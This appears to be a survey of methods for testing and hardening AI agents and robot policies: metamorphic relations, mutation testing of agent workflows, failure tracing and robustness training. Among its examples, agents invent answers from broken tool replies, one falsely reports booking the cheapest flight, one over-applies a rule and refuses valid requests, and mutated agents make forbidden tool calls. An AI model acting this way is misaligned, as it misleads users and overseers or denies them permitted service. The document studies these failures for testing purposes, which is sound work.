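The spliced episodes make these counts hard to interpret. STARLA creates them without running them from start to finish, so it replays them at the end. If the policy takes a different action from the recorded one, STARLA replaces the policy's input with the recorded state and keeps the episode if the policy then takes the recorded action. The researchers justify this as imitating a noisy sensor, and report that in at least 94% of such cases the actual and recorded states were within a cosine distance of 0.25. This is a loose standard because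 it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two lists of numbers and ignores their size. Some of the failures therefore depend on false observations that random testing never supplied. Spliced episodes can also share long stretches, so 2,367 failing episodes may contain far fewer distinct problems.

The Cart-Pole policy failed in a third of episodes under random testing, so failures were easy to find. A search is most useful when failures are rare, and these experiments don't cover that case.

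### Relations over a robot's path

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns motor commands. Benchmarks usually score these robots by the final positions of the objects. In one simulated task, a robot succeeds at "pick the apple" if it lifts the apple at least two centimeters for five consecutive frames, even if its arm hits something on the way.

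*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) defines five metamorphic relations and compares the whole path of the robot's hand before and after a change.

| Change | What the path should do |
|---|---|
| "Pick" becomes "grab" | Stay close to the original |
| An irrelevant object appears | Stay close to the original |
| The light becomes slightly brighter or dimmer | Stay close to the original |
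| "Pick the apple" becomes "Don't pick the apple" | Differ clearly |
| The apple moves | Differ roughly in proportion to the move |

The Fréchet distance measures the gap between two paths. If a person walks one path and a dog the other, and neither may turn back, it is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For the first three relations, this distance must not exceed a tolerance δ.

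Suppose the robot picks up the apple, the tester adds an object to the table, and the robot picks up the apple again along a path 0.15 meters from the first. The two runs violate the relation if δ is 0.1 meters but satisfy it if δ is 0.2 or 0.3 meters. Both runs pass the final-position check. The violation isn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers placed the extra object only ten centimeters from the target, and a robot might reasonably take a slightly different path to avoid it.

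The study covered five models (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on two simulated robots. The four tasks were picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another, and putting it in another. The researchers started from 1,864 successful runs and applied every relation to each, which gave 9,320 altered runs.

| Tolerance | Failed only the success check | Violated only the relation | Both |
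|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The number of violations is weak evidence of how robust the robots are. Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they had observed, so roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of runs were bound to exceed them, and 77%, 48% and 25% did. They also don't report distances between repeated runs of the same unaltered task, so some violations may be ordinary variation between runs.

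The robot failed its task in 56% of the runs that violated a relation at a tolerance of 0.2 meters, and in 37% of those that didn't. A changed path is therefore only a weak sign of failure, and 41% of the failed runs violated no relation at this tolerance.

Two experts watched videos of 192 sampled failures, and their review provides the best argument for the method. Violations often exposed collisions, jerky corrections and needlessly long paths, which the success check tends to accept. Adding an object produced the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 model-task pairings at the loosest tolerance.

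### Which physical changes are harmless

A metamorphic relation that compares the robot's paths is valid only if the original movement is still correct after the change. If a lamp dims or a camera shifts, the hand should still go to the same place. If the table rises by four centimeters, the task is still possible but the old path is wrong, so a tester should check only the outcome. Other changes make the task harder, for example by hiding the target or interfering with the robot's grip.

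Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept every task the same and altered only the robot's hardware and setup, in 11 ways and at five levels of severity. They tested nine models in simulation, with 500 runs per condition. Averaged over the eight models that ran every set of tasks, success fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Only the mildest level had little effect, with success at 91.4%. The table shows some of the results at the middle level.

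| Change | Success | Right movement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of about 1 cm in the hand position reported to the model | 93% | The same |
| Commands 20% too strong or too weak | 91% | The same, with adjusted commands |
| Table 4 cm higher or lower | 85% | Different |
| Gripper pads 15% larger or smaller | 85% | May need a different grip |
| Commands rotated by 10° | 75% | The same, with adjusted commands |
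| Robot's base moved 5 cm and turned 10° | 69% | Different |
| Camera turned 10° | 60% | The same |
| Camera moved 20° around the workspace | 45% | The same |

The two most harmful changes in the table did not alter the correct movement, so the drop in success is a failure of the models as long as the camera still shows what they need. In about 5% of the episodes with altered cameras, a goal object was never visible, but these are too few episodes to explain the losses. One model's success rate fell to 23% on a set of tasks in which every object stayed in view.

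Cui and colleagues tested the rotated commands by replaying human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied, and these succeeded about as often as before. A controller that knew about the fault could therefore still do the task, but the models had to discover the fault from how the arm drifted. Oversized gripper pads, by contrast, made the task itself harder. In one task, the robot could still grasp a mug but dropped it on the way to the microwave, and no model succeeded in more than two of 22 attempts with the largest pads.

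Noise in the reported hand position looks harmless partly because two of the models never use that input, and it barely affects most of the others. When the researchers added two centimeters of noise to the motor controller's estimate of the hand position instead, one model's success rate fell to 47%, compared with 96% when only the report was noisy. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested other models and found that they kept only 39% of their success when the hand position was noisy, so this noise isn't harmless in general.

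Changes in lighting and background are the most likely to be harmless in practice as well as in principle. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one simulated policy succeeded in 95% of runs with altered lighting and 94% with altered backgrounds, but in 66% with a moved camera. *RoboLab* (2026), also using simulation, reports 90–100% success under altered lighting. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested π0.5, a widely used model, on a physical robot. The model succeeded in 18 of 20 trials across two tasks under normal conditions, 12 when the white light was dimmer and a colored light cycled, 9 with a checkered tablecloth, and 7 with irrelevant objects on the table. Chance could explain the drop under changed lighting but is unlikely to explain the other two.

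A change can also do harm because it comes as a surprise. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) runs each task in an unchanged world, in one that is different from the start, and in one that changes while the robot is working. This separates two losses:

loss from the new conditions = success when unchanged − success when changed from the start

loss from the surprise = success when changed from the start − success when changed midway

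In one example, a robot has to put a block in a container. It succeeds when the container is in a different position from the start, but if the container moves while the robot is holding the block, the robot sets the block down beside the container.

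## Mutating the agent to judge its test suite

If a developer accidentally deletes a rule from an agent's prompt or gives the agent the wrong tool, a test should fail. Mutation testing introduces such mistakes deliberately to judge the test suite rather than the agent. Agent test suites are likely to have gaps, since *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that developers of AI agents still write mostly conventional regression tests, and that tests for forbidden actions and multi-step tool use are much less systematic.

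### Breaking an airline's customer service

Kahani and Bagherzadeh illustrate their method with a sample program from OpenAI in which three agents handle customer service for an airline. A triage agent receives each message. It hands the conversation to an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, or to a seat-booking agent, which can change a passenger's seat. Both can hand the conversation back to the triage agent. The program therefore has two tools, two permissions to use them and four hand-offs. The researchers' description also lists four restrictions, which forbid each agent to use any tool that isn't its own.

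Their fourteen mutation operators each change one element of this structure. Applied wherever they fit, they produce 35 mutants.

| Family | Operator | Airline mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-offs | Remove a hand-off | 4 |
| | Redirect it to a different agent | 4 |
| | Reverse its direction | 0 |
| | Add a hand-off that shouldn't exist | 3 |
| Tools | Take a permitted tool away from an agent | 2 |
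| | Give the agent a different tool instead | 2 |
| | Make a tool return errors or garbled replies | 4 |
| | Rename a tool | 2 |
| Restrictions | Replace a restriction with a permission | 4 |
| | Replace a permission with a restriction | 2 |
| | Remove a restriction without adding a permission | 4 |
| Agents | Remove an agent | 2 |
| | Swap two agents' instructions | 0 |
| | Delete an agent's instructions | 2 |

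Two operators produce nothing here, because every hand-off already has its reverse and the two specialists have identical instructions. At least one of the three added hand-offs must duplicate another or send an agent to itself, because three agents allow only six hand-offs between different agents and four already exist.

The same structure provides 13 tests, one for each agent to reach, each permitted tool to use, each hand-off to make and each forbidden call to provoke. A language model turns each test into a customer's message, such as a request for a different seat.

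### Three ways to kill a mutant

These tests have no expected answers. The researchers instead compare the mutant's run with the original's, using three criteria:

- **Coordination:** the runs differ in the tools used, the hand-offs made or the calls blocked, regardless of order.
- **Outcome:** one version completes the task and the other refuses or reports that it can't, or the steps come in a different sequence.
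- **Safety:** an agent successfully uses a tool that the original workflow forbids it to use.

If a mutant lacks the hand-off from triage to the FAQ agent, a question about baggage no longer leads to a hand-off or a lookup, so the coordination changes. If the lookup tool returns an error instead, the FAQ agent still calls it and the coordination can stay the same, but the agent can no longer answer, so the outcome changes. If the FAQ agent gains permission to change seats and uses it, the mutant is dead by the safety criterion even if the passenger gets the right seat.

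None of the three criteria checks whether the agent's answer is true. An earlier study of the same workflows, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), gave the airline agents garbled tool replies and found that the agents sometimes produced plausible-looking answers from them. Such an answer involves the same tools and could look like a completed task, so all three criteria could miss it.

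The criteria can also count a harmless change as detectable. A renamed tool appears in the log under its new name, so the set of tools differs even if the agent does everything right. This probably explains why all 45 renamed tools in the study counted as detectable. Developers' own tests might not fail then, and shouldn't if the agent still does its job.

Chance differences can kill mutants too. Each message ran three times, and it killed a mutant if at least two of the three runs differed from the original's most common run. If an unmutated workflow takes its usual path 80% of the time, at least two of three new runs will differ from that path with probability

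3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

With five relevant messages, the chance of at least one false kill is 42%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say they report the rate of such kills but give no figure.

### Ten workflows

The full study covers ten workflows built with the same OpenAI toolkit, including research assistants and investment analysts. Together they have 49 agents and 47 tools. The researchers capped the number of mutants per operator, which left 1,084. They ran the agents 29,601 times on GPT-4.1-mini, an old, small model.

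The table shows the share of detectable mutants that each of four test suites killed. The smoke tests cover agents within two hand-offs of the entry point, as a developer's quick check might. For each agent, the task suite has one test for reaching it and, if it has any tools, one for using a tool. The random suite contains a tenth of all possible tests, and the reference suite contains all of them.

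| Suite | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke tests | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task suite | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random suite | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Reference suite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detectable mutants | 983 | 1,010 | 177 |

By the outcome criterion, the smoke tests caught every mutant in which an agent or a permitted tool was missing, but only 55% of those with an added hand-off, 38% of those with a deleted instruction and 28% of those with a removed restriction. A missing tool causes a failure as soon as a customer needs it, but an agent may never use an extra hand-off.

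Coverage mattered most for faulty tools. The smoke tests try every permitted tool of the agents they reach, and they caught 73% of the tools that returned errors or garbled replies. The task suite tries only one tool per agent and caught 26%.

The researchers created the three smaller suites to represent common practice, rather than using tests written by developers. The suites also differ greatly in size. On the airline example, the reference suite has 13 tests, the task suite five and the random suite about one. Across all ten workflows, a random tenth of the tests still caught almost half of the detectable mutants. Showing that the choice of tests matters, and not just their number, would require comparing suites of equal size.

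### Why the reference suite scores 100%

The reference suite's perfect score follows from the definition:

mutation score = mutants the suite kills / mutants that at least one possible test kills.

The reference suite contains every possible test, and the score counts only mutants that at least one of those tests kills, so the reference suite always gets a full score. In the airline example, the researchers made four mutants with faulty tools. The reference suite detected three of them by outcome, so the score excludes the fourth and the suite gets 3/3.

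Across the study, the full test set killed 91% of the 1,084 mutants by coordination and 93% by outcome. Leaving out the survivors is fair if they behave exactly like the original, but some may be faults that every test missed. Of 80 mutants with faulty tools, 18 never changed the outcome. A tool that returns only errors or garbage should affect any task that needs it, so agents may have hidden some of these faults by inventing answers.

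The reference suite is still useful for measuring other test suites. The smoke tests caught 71.7% of the mutants that the full set of tests could catch, or about 65% of all 1,084 mutants.

### What a removed restriction changes

Ordinary suites caught removed restrictions least often, at 19–28% by outcome. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that removing a restriction quietly gives an agent a capability it seldom uses. By their own definition, however, the agent gains nothing, because it still lacks permission to call the tool. Elsewhere they write that lifting a restriction can let a blocked call through. The results favor the definition, since none of the 126 removed restrictions led to a forbidden call. When the researchers replaced the same number of restrictions with permissions, 116 of the replacements led to one.

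If the tool stays uncallable, the only difference a test can detect may be in the log, where a blocked call no longer counts as a breach of a restriction. That difference appears only if the agent attempts the call. In the earlier study, a language model wrote up to five messages per restriction to tempt an agent into a forbidden call. A stand-in for the tool logged any attempt and returned a refusal. The agents made the targeted call in only 23 of 248 cases (9%), and in none of the four airline cases.

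Yet removing a restriction changed the coordination in 91 of 126 cases (72%). Both studies used the same model and the same ten workflows, so attempted calls probably don't explain most of these kills. The agents may have behaved differently because something in their setup mentioned the restrictions, or the runs may have differed by chance. Running the same tests on a second, unmutated copy of each workflow would show how many kills are false.

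The low scores for removed restrictions are therefore poor evidence that ordinary tests miss dangerous permissions. The safety scores are better evidence because they count only forbidden calls that succeeded. All 177 mutants used for these scores either had a restriction replaced with a permission or received the wrong tool. Ordinary test suites caught 40–56% of them.

Even some of these forbidden calls may be harmless. In all ten workflows, the number of restrictions equals the number of agent–tool pairs without a permission. This suggests the software that analyzed the workflows recorded a restriction wherever a developer simply hadn't given an agent a tool. If the triage agent looks up the baggage allowance itself, it violates such a restriction, but the customer gets the same answer.

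### When developers look only at the average

Developers often judge an update by whether the overall pass rate falls, which is a much less sensitive check than comparing records of each run. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, put seven defects into the *τ²-Bench* airline agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, and tested whether two suites detected them. One suite was the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks, and the other was 90 scenarios that a language model had generated from the airline's policy and the tool descriptions. A suite detected a defect if its pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero. The table shows the change in pass rate in percentage points.

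| Defect | Hand-written tasks | Generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | +6 | −4 |
| One policy condition reversed | −6 | 0 |
| Cancellation tool removed | +4 | −8 |
| Tool parameter renamed | −12 | −10 |
| Agent always transfers to a human | +2 | −14 |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | −14 | −2 |
| Conversation cut to the last four turns | +8 | +4 |

The hand-written tasks detected none of the seven defects, and the generated scenarios detected only the constant transfers to a human. (The hand-written tasks' 14-point fall didn't count because its interval included zero.)

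Much of this failure was predictable before the defects went in. If a defect affects only tasks that involve the damaged part, then

largest possible fall = affected tasks that passed before / all tasks.

Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involved the cancellation tool, and the original agent had passed three of them. Removing the tool could therefore lower the pass rate by at most six percentage points, below the ten-point threshold. All three failed without the tool, but results on the other tasks also varied, and the total rose from 25 passes to 27.

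Counting only the seven relevant tasks reveals the damage, a 43-point drop in the pass rate. Even that figure depends on luck. When Yadav ran each of these tasks three more times, the original agent passed 3 of 21 runs, all on one task, and the agent without the tool passed none. A test that the original agent already fails can't reveal new damage, and the original agent passed only half of the hand-written tasks.

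The hand-written tasks did not detect the increase in transfers to a human, for a different reason. Transfers rose from 36% to 84% of conversations, but an agent that only transfers customers still passes the tasks that require the database to stay unchanged. On the generated scenarios, a language model that read the conversations recorded a 22-point fall, while checks of the final database showed a seven-point fall, which could be due to chance.

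Kahani and Bagherzadeh's best ordinary suite caught 72% of mutants by coordination, but they counted a kill whenever a single message led to a different record. By that standard, one cancellation request would have exposed the missing tool. Yadav's results are rough, because each scenario ran once per version and each defect had only one example, but they show that a suite can have a higher pass rate even when one of its tests fails because of a fault.

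### Changes that a good agent should ignore

Bhardwaj's framework AgentAssay has twelve operators that mutate an agent's prompt, tools, model or context (the material it receives for a task), though not every mutation is a fault.

| Part | Operator | Should the agent still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym | Yes |
| | Reorder the instructions | Yes, unless the order sets priorities |
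| | Add irrelevant text | Yes |
| | Delete an instruction | Not if the task depends on it |
| Tools | Remove a tool | Not if the task needs it |
| | Reorder the list of tools | Yes |
| | Put misleading information in a tool's description | Perhaps not |
| Model | Switch to another model of similar ability | Ideally |
| | Switch to an older or weaker version | Perhaps not |
| Context | Cut off part of the material | Not if the task needs it |
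| | Add irrelevant passages | Yes |
| | Reorder the passages | Yes |

Six of the twelve changes should normally leave the result the same. Bhardwaj uses two of them, reordering the tools and reordering the documents, as metamorphic relations elsewhere in the paper. A changed result counts against the agent there, but in favor of the tests in the mutation score.

Suppose a tester makes one mutant with each of the 12 operators, and the suite catches the six mutants whose operators aren't marked "yes". If the agent is robust, the other six survive and the suite scores 6/12, or 50%. If the agent fails after every harmless change, the same suite scores 12/12, even though the tests are no better.

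Bhardwaj recognizes that a well-designed agent should tolerate synonyms and reordering but react to a missing instruction. The framework also excludes mutants that show no significant difference from the original after a set number of runs. Excluding them raises the robust agent's score to 6/6, but the fragile agent still has 12/12, so two very different agents both score 100%. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the harmless changes, which test the agent, separately from the harmful ones, which test the suite.

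A mutant is killed if the suite's verdict changes, if the pass rate differs significantly and by a minimum amount, or if the distribution of outputs or steps differs significantly. Another weakness is that the first condition makes no allowance for chance. If the required success rate is 85%, an agent whose true rate is 90% will pass in about half of all batches of 200 runs and get an inconclusive verdict in nearly all the rest. Two batches from the same unmutated agent will therefore disagree about half the time, and each disagreement would count as a kill.

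Bhardwaj also derives a lower bound on the chance that a suite with mutation score τ detects a real regression of size δ:

τ · (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ₀ is a scale set by the average effect of a single mutation. With a score of 80% and a regression of size δ₀, the bound is 51%. The derivation assumes that the coupling effect holds for agents, which Bhardwaj acknowledges nobody has validated at scale. The paper reports no mutation scores, and its experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation, so the operators remain a proposal.

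### Faults that a model writes

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) starts from a list of faults worth catching, such as "skip identity checks" or "reveal personal data when asked directly", rather than applying fixed operators. A language model rewrites the prompt so that it contains one of these faults but still looks like something a careless developer might have written.

In TDAD, one coding agent turns a written specification into tests, some of which stay hidden. A second edits the new agent's prompt until the new agent passes the visible tests. A third then writes the faulty prompts without seeing any tests. All three coding agents and the new agent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

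Before a faulty prompt counts as a mutant, a probe checks that the fault has taken effect. For "skip identity checks", the probe could ask to cancel an order without identification and check the log for a cancellation. If the agent still refuses to cancel, the model gets more attempts, up to five by default. The probe succeeded for 87% of the faults, and Rehan excluded the rest. The harness then runs the visible tests on each remaining mutant, and a single failed test kills it.

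Rehan applied this to four agents, each with six or seven faults, and repeated the whole process three times. An updated specification then added requirements, such as a manager's approval for large expenses. The table gives average mutation scores and the average share of hidden tests that the unmutated agent passed.

| Agent | Mutation score, first version | Hidden tests passed | Mutation score, updated version | Hidden tests passed |
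|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 100% | 98% | 100% | 63% |
| Data analysis | 94% | 97% | 100% | 88% |
| On-call incidents | 86% | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| Expense approval | 100% | 99% | 100% | 82% |

The tests missed two faults in the first versions. In one of three runs, they failed to catch a data agent that invented numbers. In both successful runs for the incident agent, they failed to catch that it no longer looked up the runbook, the written procedure for handling an incident. Each missed fault shows a developer which test is missing, which is more useful than the percentage.

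The high scores should be treated with some caution because they cover only runs in which the prompt eventually passed all the visible tests (11 of 12 for the first versions and 7 of 12 for the updated ones). Rehan also warns that excluding faults that never took effect may overstate the quality of the tests. If the tests would have missed all of these faults, counting them would lower the average score across both versions from about 97% to 85%.

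Random failures may also have inflated the scores. A typical suite had about 40 visible tests. If an unmutated agent passes each test 98% of the time, it will fail at least one test in 55% of full runs, and one failure is enough to kill a mutant. Rehan recommends repeating each test to measure its reliability but didn't do so in this study.

The list of faults may also have helped the agent that writes the tests. That agent receives the specification, which includes the list, so unless the software removes the list first, the agent had it before writing the tests.

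### What the score says about the agent

A mutation score depends on both the test suite and the agent, so it can fall because the agent gets better. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never took a forbidden action unless pushed, their ordinary suites would score zero for safety. A developer can use mutation scores to compare two suites on the same agent, as muPRL does for learned controllers, but not to rank agents by robustness.

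A perfect mutation score also does not mean that the agent works. Rehan's updated customer support agent passed only 63% of its hidden tests, although the visible tests caught every fault that took effect. The mutation score covers only the listed faults, while the hidden tests included paraphrases and borderline cases on which the prompt had never been tested.

The probes come closer to measuring the agent's own robustness, because they check its behavior without relying on the test suite. If the agent still asks for identification after five attempts to remove the rule from its prompt, it may be robust to that fault. But the faulty prompts may have been badly written, so the 13% of faults that never took effect are only weak evidence of robustness.

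A mutation can even improve an agent. After Yadav deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule, the agent's success rate on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved the rule rose by 31 percentage points. The original agent had applied the rule too widely and refused requests it should have granted. A test suite that checks only whether behavior changed would have counted the mutant as killed. To learn that the original prompt was at fault, a developer has to check which version treated the customers correctly.

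## Tracing failures and training against them

Suppose a tester rewords the request for the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on Friday and also changes how the search tool lists prices. Instead of giving only each flight's total price, the tool now gives a base fare first and then the total.

| Flight | Base fare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $120 | $210 |
| 34 | $150 | $180 |

The agent should choose flight 34, but it holds a seat on flight 12, pays $210 and reports that it booked the cheapest flight. To fix this, the developer has to find out which change caused the failure and at which step the run went wrong.

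### From the failure back to its cause

The tester first runs the agent with neither change, with each one alone and with both. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs with the original reply and in one of ten with the altered reply, regardless of the wording. The new price list is then responsible. When there are many changes, testers can use delta debugging, an older software method. *DDOR* (2026) explains that this method tests subsets of the changes to find a minimal set that still causes the failure. With an agent, testers need to run each subset several times.

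Next, the tester compares failed runs with successful ones. The runs first differ when the agent holds a seat, so the choice of flight is the most likely cause. Later differences are much less informative. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web agent had chosen and let the agent continue. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the new run as in the old one in only 28% of pairs, often because the two runs were already on different pages.

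To confirm the cause, the tester can restore the original input at successive steps. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses a version of this, showing the agent an outdated or empty observation, then the current one after a set number of further actions. For the flight agent, the tester restarts the failed run from three points, ten times each, with and without the original price list.

| Restart point | Altered reply left in place | Original reply restored |
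|---|---|---|
| Before the agent chooses a flight | 1 success | 9 successes |
| After it holds the seat | 1 success | 6 successes |
| After it pays | 0 successes | 0 successes |

The middle column is a control, because a restarted agent may recover by luck without any correction. The error can be reversed while the agent is only holding a seat, but not after it pays. The harm occurs at payment, but the agent had already chosen the wrong flight. Shah (2026) warns in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it.

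The tester can also replace a single action, here by holding flight 34 instead, and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this to test how well models diagnose failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. The diagnosing model picks one step and one new action. The software restores the exact state before that step, and the original agent continues from there five times. The score is

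causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Earlier systems such as *CausalFlow* (2026) also replace steps and rerun the rest, but Canale and Soulis point out that these systems don't report the second term. The 62 failures in the test were consistent, and the original agents recovered from them in only 3.5% of restarts. The best of 13 models scored 51 points, and there were five runs that none of the models repaired. Forcing a strong model to correct the last step lowered its score by 17 points, presumably because the damage was often irreversible by then.

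A successful repair doesn't prove that the agent first went wrong at that step. For example, releasing the seat on flight 12 before paying would also fix the booking. The method also requires an environment that the tester can restore exactly, which rules out most live websites.

Many studies instead ask a person or a model to read the log and label the first mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed coding runs from successive steps and estimated the chance of success at each. For 66% of the labels from four frontier models, the chance of success didn't fall at the labeled step. Some of those labels may still be right. For example, the flight agent chooses wrongly in nine runs out of ten, so its chance of success is already about 10% before it chooses and can fall only slightly afterwards. Restarting the agent before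 and after the choice would therefore not expose this mistake, but replacing the action would.

### Counting an early error only once

One error can produce several symptoms. If the agent calls the hotel search instead of the flight search, its arguments and its result will be wrong too. Counting these as three errors would suggest that the agent is bad at filling in arguments, when its only mistake was choosing the wrong tool.

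Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, designed a scorer that separates choosing a tool, filling in its arguments and using its reply. They made 14 kinds of change, at three levels of severity, to 48 tasks that each require a single tool call. The changes fall into four families, and every model also ran the original tasks once for each family. With seven models, that makes

7 × (4 × 48 + 14 × 3 × 48) = 15,456 cases.

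| What changed | Success | Main source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% | |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% | Wrong tool |
| The user's request | 77.3% | Wrong tool |
| Errors and status messages while the tool runs | 68.8% | Misjudged status or result |
| The content of the tool's reply | 45.5% | Wrong value |

The scorer checks in a fixed order whether the agent made a call, used a valid format, chose the right tool, gave the right arguments and handled the result. It also lists the later errors that each family of changes can cause indirectly. If the visible error is on that list, the scorer traces it back to the earliest stage that could explain it and counts the failure only there. When tool names or descriptions had changed, the visible error differed from the source in 35% of failures.

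Because of this list, the results partly reflect what the researchers expected each change to break. They checked 98 failures and concluded that correcting the error at its source would have fixed 71. But 48 of the 71 contained only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 failures in which one error had led to others are a better test, and the correction worked in 23 of them.

Two small trials with GPT-5.4-mini provide more direct evidence. On 30 tasks with altered tool names, showing clear names beside the altered ones raised successes from 21 to 30. On 30 tasks with altered requests, telling the model to reason carefully about the arguments left successes at 21. Zheng and colleagues take the second result to confirm that the real problem was choosing the tool, but the instruction may have been useless. A fairer check would be to also help the model choose the tool on those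 same tasks.

The low score for altered replies includes some tasks that were probably impossible. One of the four kinds of change in this family removed information from the reply, and models succeeded in 14% of those cases. At the highest severity, a human reviewer could recover any of the answer in only seven of 20 cases. Without this kind of change, the family's success rate would be about 56%, still the lowest of the four families.

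Combining two changes lowered success further, to 45% at medium severity, compared with 62% for the more harmful change alone. Some of this drop would be expected even if the changes didn't interact. Multiplying the average success rates for the two changes gives about 55% at medium severity and 21% at high severity. The measured rate at high severity was 20%, so the evidence for an interaction comes mostly from the medium setting.

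### The same functions in different tools

An airline can offer its booking functions to an agent as separate tools for searching, holding and paying, or as one tool with an "operation" field. The agent can do the same things either way, but its performance can differ depending on the schema, which is the description of the tools it receives. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this effect "schema bias" in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They tested eleven models on 2,748 tasks with up to 32 schemas, and checked that each schema allowed the same underlying actions.

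Success ranged from 0% to 97% across models and schemas, so the figures for single models are more informative. Merging all the tools in a domain into one lowered the nine open models' success by a median of 19 percentage points. Gemma-4-12B fell from 79% to zero, while Qwen3.5-27B lost one point. Splitting tools, reordering arguments and removing descriptions did little harm. The two closed models' success varied by 32 points between schemas.

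Most of the older models also did badly when one action required several calls, for example to open a transaction, enter each argument and then commit. Every extra call is another chance to make a mistake, so this isn't purely a matter of presentation. Merging is better evidence of schema bias, since each action still takes one call.

The type of failure depended on the schema. With merged tools, agents kept calling the old tool names, and the software rejected the calls. Liu and colleagues reran the tasks and executed the action each rejected call was meant to perform. Qwen3-30B, which had fallen from 77% to 7%, regained 69 points, so nearly all of its drop came from choosing the right action but writing the call incorrectly. When the schema required transactions, agents used transactions they had never opened or failed to commit them. When agents had to look up a tool's definition before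 using it, they tended to finish without an error message but with wrong arguments.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate correct runs, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. The mixed training data used seven schemas, including the original and the three others in the table.

| Schema | Untrained | Supervised, mixed | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixed |
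|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| One merged tool | 36% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| Transactions | 28% | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Definitions looked up first | 7% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

More practice with the original tools barely helped with transactions or looked-up definitions. Reinforcement learning on the mixture recovered much of the lost performance without lowering success on the original schema, whereas supervised training lowered it by eight points. Training isn't always necessary. One sentence explaining the convention raised success by 28 points with merged tools and 45 points with looked-up definitions, but only six with transactions.

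### Training on randomly varied tasks

Robot developers often use domain randomization, which means training a controller in simulations with randomly varied lighting, friction or weights so that the real world is more likely to resemble something in its training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply this method to tool use in *AgentRobustBench*. Their benchmark makes 22 kinds of change to 199 tasks, and they used 16 of those kinds to alter 3,905 separate training tasks.

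If p(δ) is the share of training tasks with change δ, and r(δ) is the agent's average reward on them, training tries to maximize

the sum of p(δ) · r(δ) over all 16 changes.

The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each task. Each attempt can earn up to one point for a valid format and up to three for the right tool and arguments. The changes are random, whereas adversarial training searches for the changes that currently do the most harm.

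The table compares the starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, with two versions that the same method trained on original or altered tasks.

| Test tasks | Before training | Trained on original tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typos and paraphrases | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Duplicate or similar tools added | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool names, costs or response times | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
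| Tool errors (not in training) | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training on altered tasks led to a success rate of 46.3% across all altered tasks, compared with 40.4% after training on the originals. Performance on the original tasks showed no sign of falling, although 199 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop. Among the kinds of change used in training, nearly all the improvement came from tasks with misleading tool information. Adding duplicate tools to the training data made no difference on tests with duplicate tools.

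The gain on tool errors, which training had never included, surprised Zhou and colleagues most. In one case, a bank's balance lookup timed out, and the model trained on original tasks asked the customer for the account token again instead of retrying. Training on altered tasks reduced such failures to call a tool from 380 to about 240, out of 1,194 tests. The researchers conclude that the agent learned to persist.

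Tool errors lowered the score by 24 points for the starting model, 32 points for the model trained on original tasks, and 23 points for the model trained on altered ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a weakness that training on the original tasks introduced. Each version also had only one training run, and runs can differ a lot. When Liu and colleagues repeated their mixed supervised training four times, success on the original schema ranged from 42% to 84%.

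Persistence can be harmful too. If a payment times out after the airline has charged the card, an agent that retries may charge the customer twice. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes training that includes both recoverable errors and fatal ones, after which the agent should stop.

### Training with noise inside the model

Wang and colleagues, whose definition of probabilistic robustness covers changes to the agent's own model, also propose a way to train for it. Their method, SPrPO, leaves the tasks alone and multiplies signals inside the network by 1 + ξ, where ξ is random noise. The objective is the agent's expected reward, averaged over the noise. For each internal unit c, the noise has standard deviation

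σ_c = ρ · m / √S_c,

where S_c measures how sensitive the training objective is to that unit, m estimates how much the agent is currently improving, and ρ sets the overall level. Sensitive units therefore get less noise.

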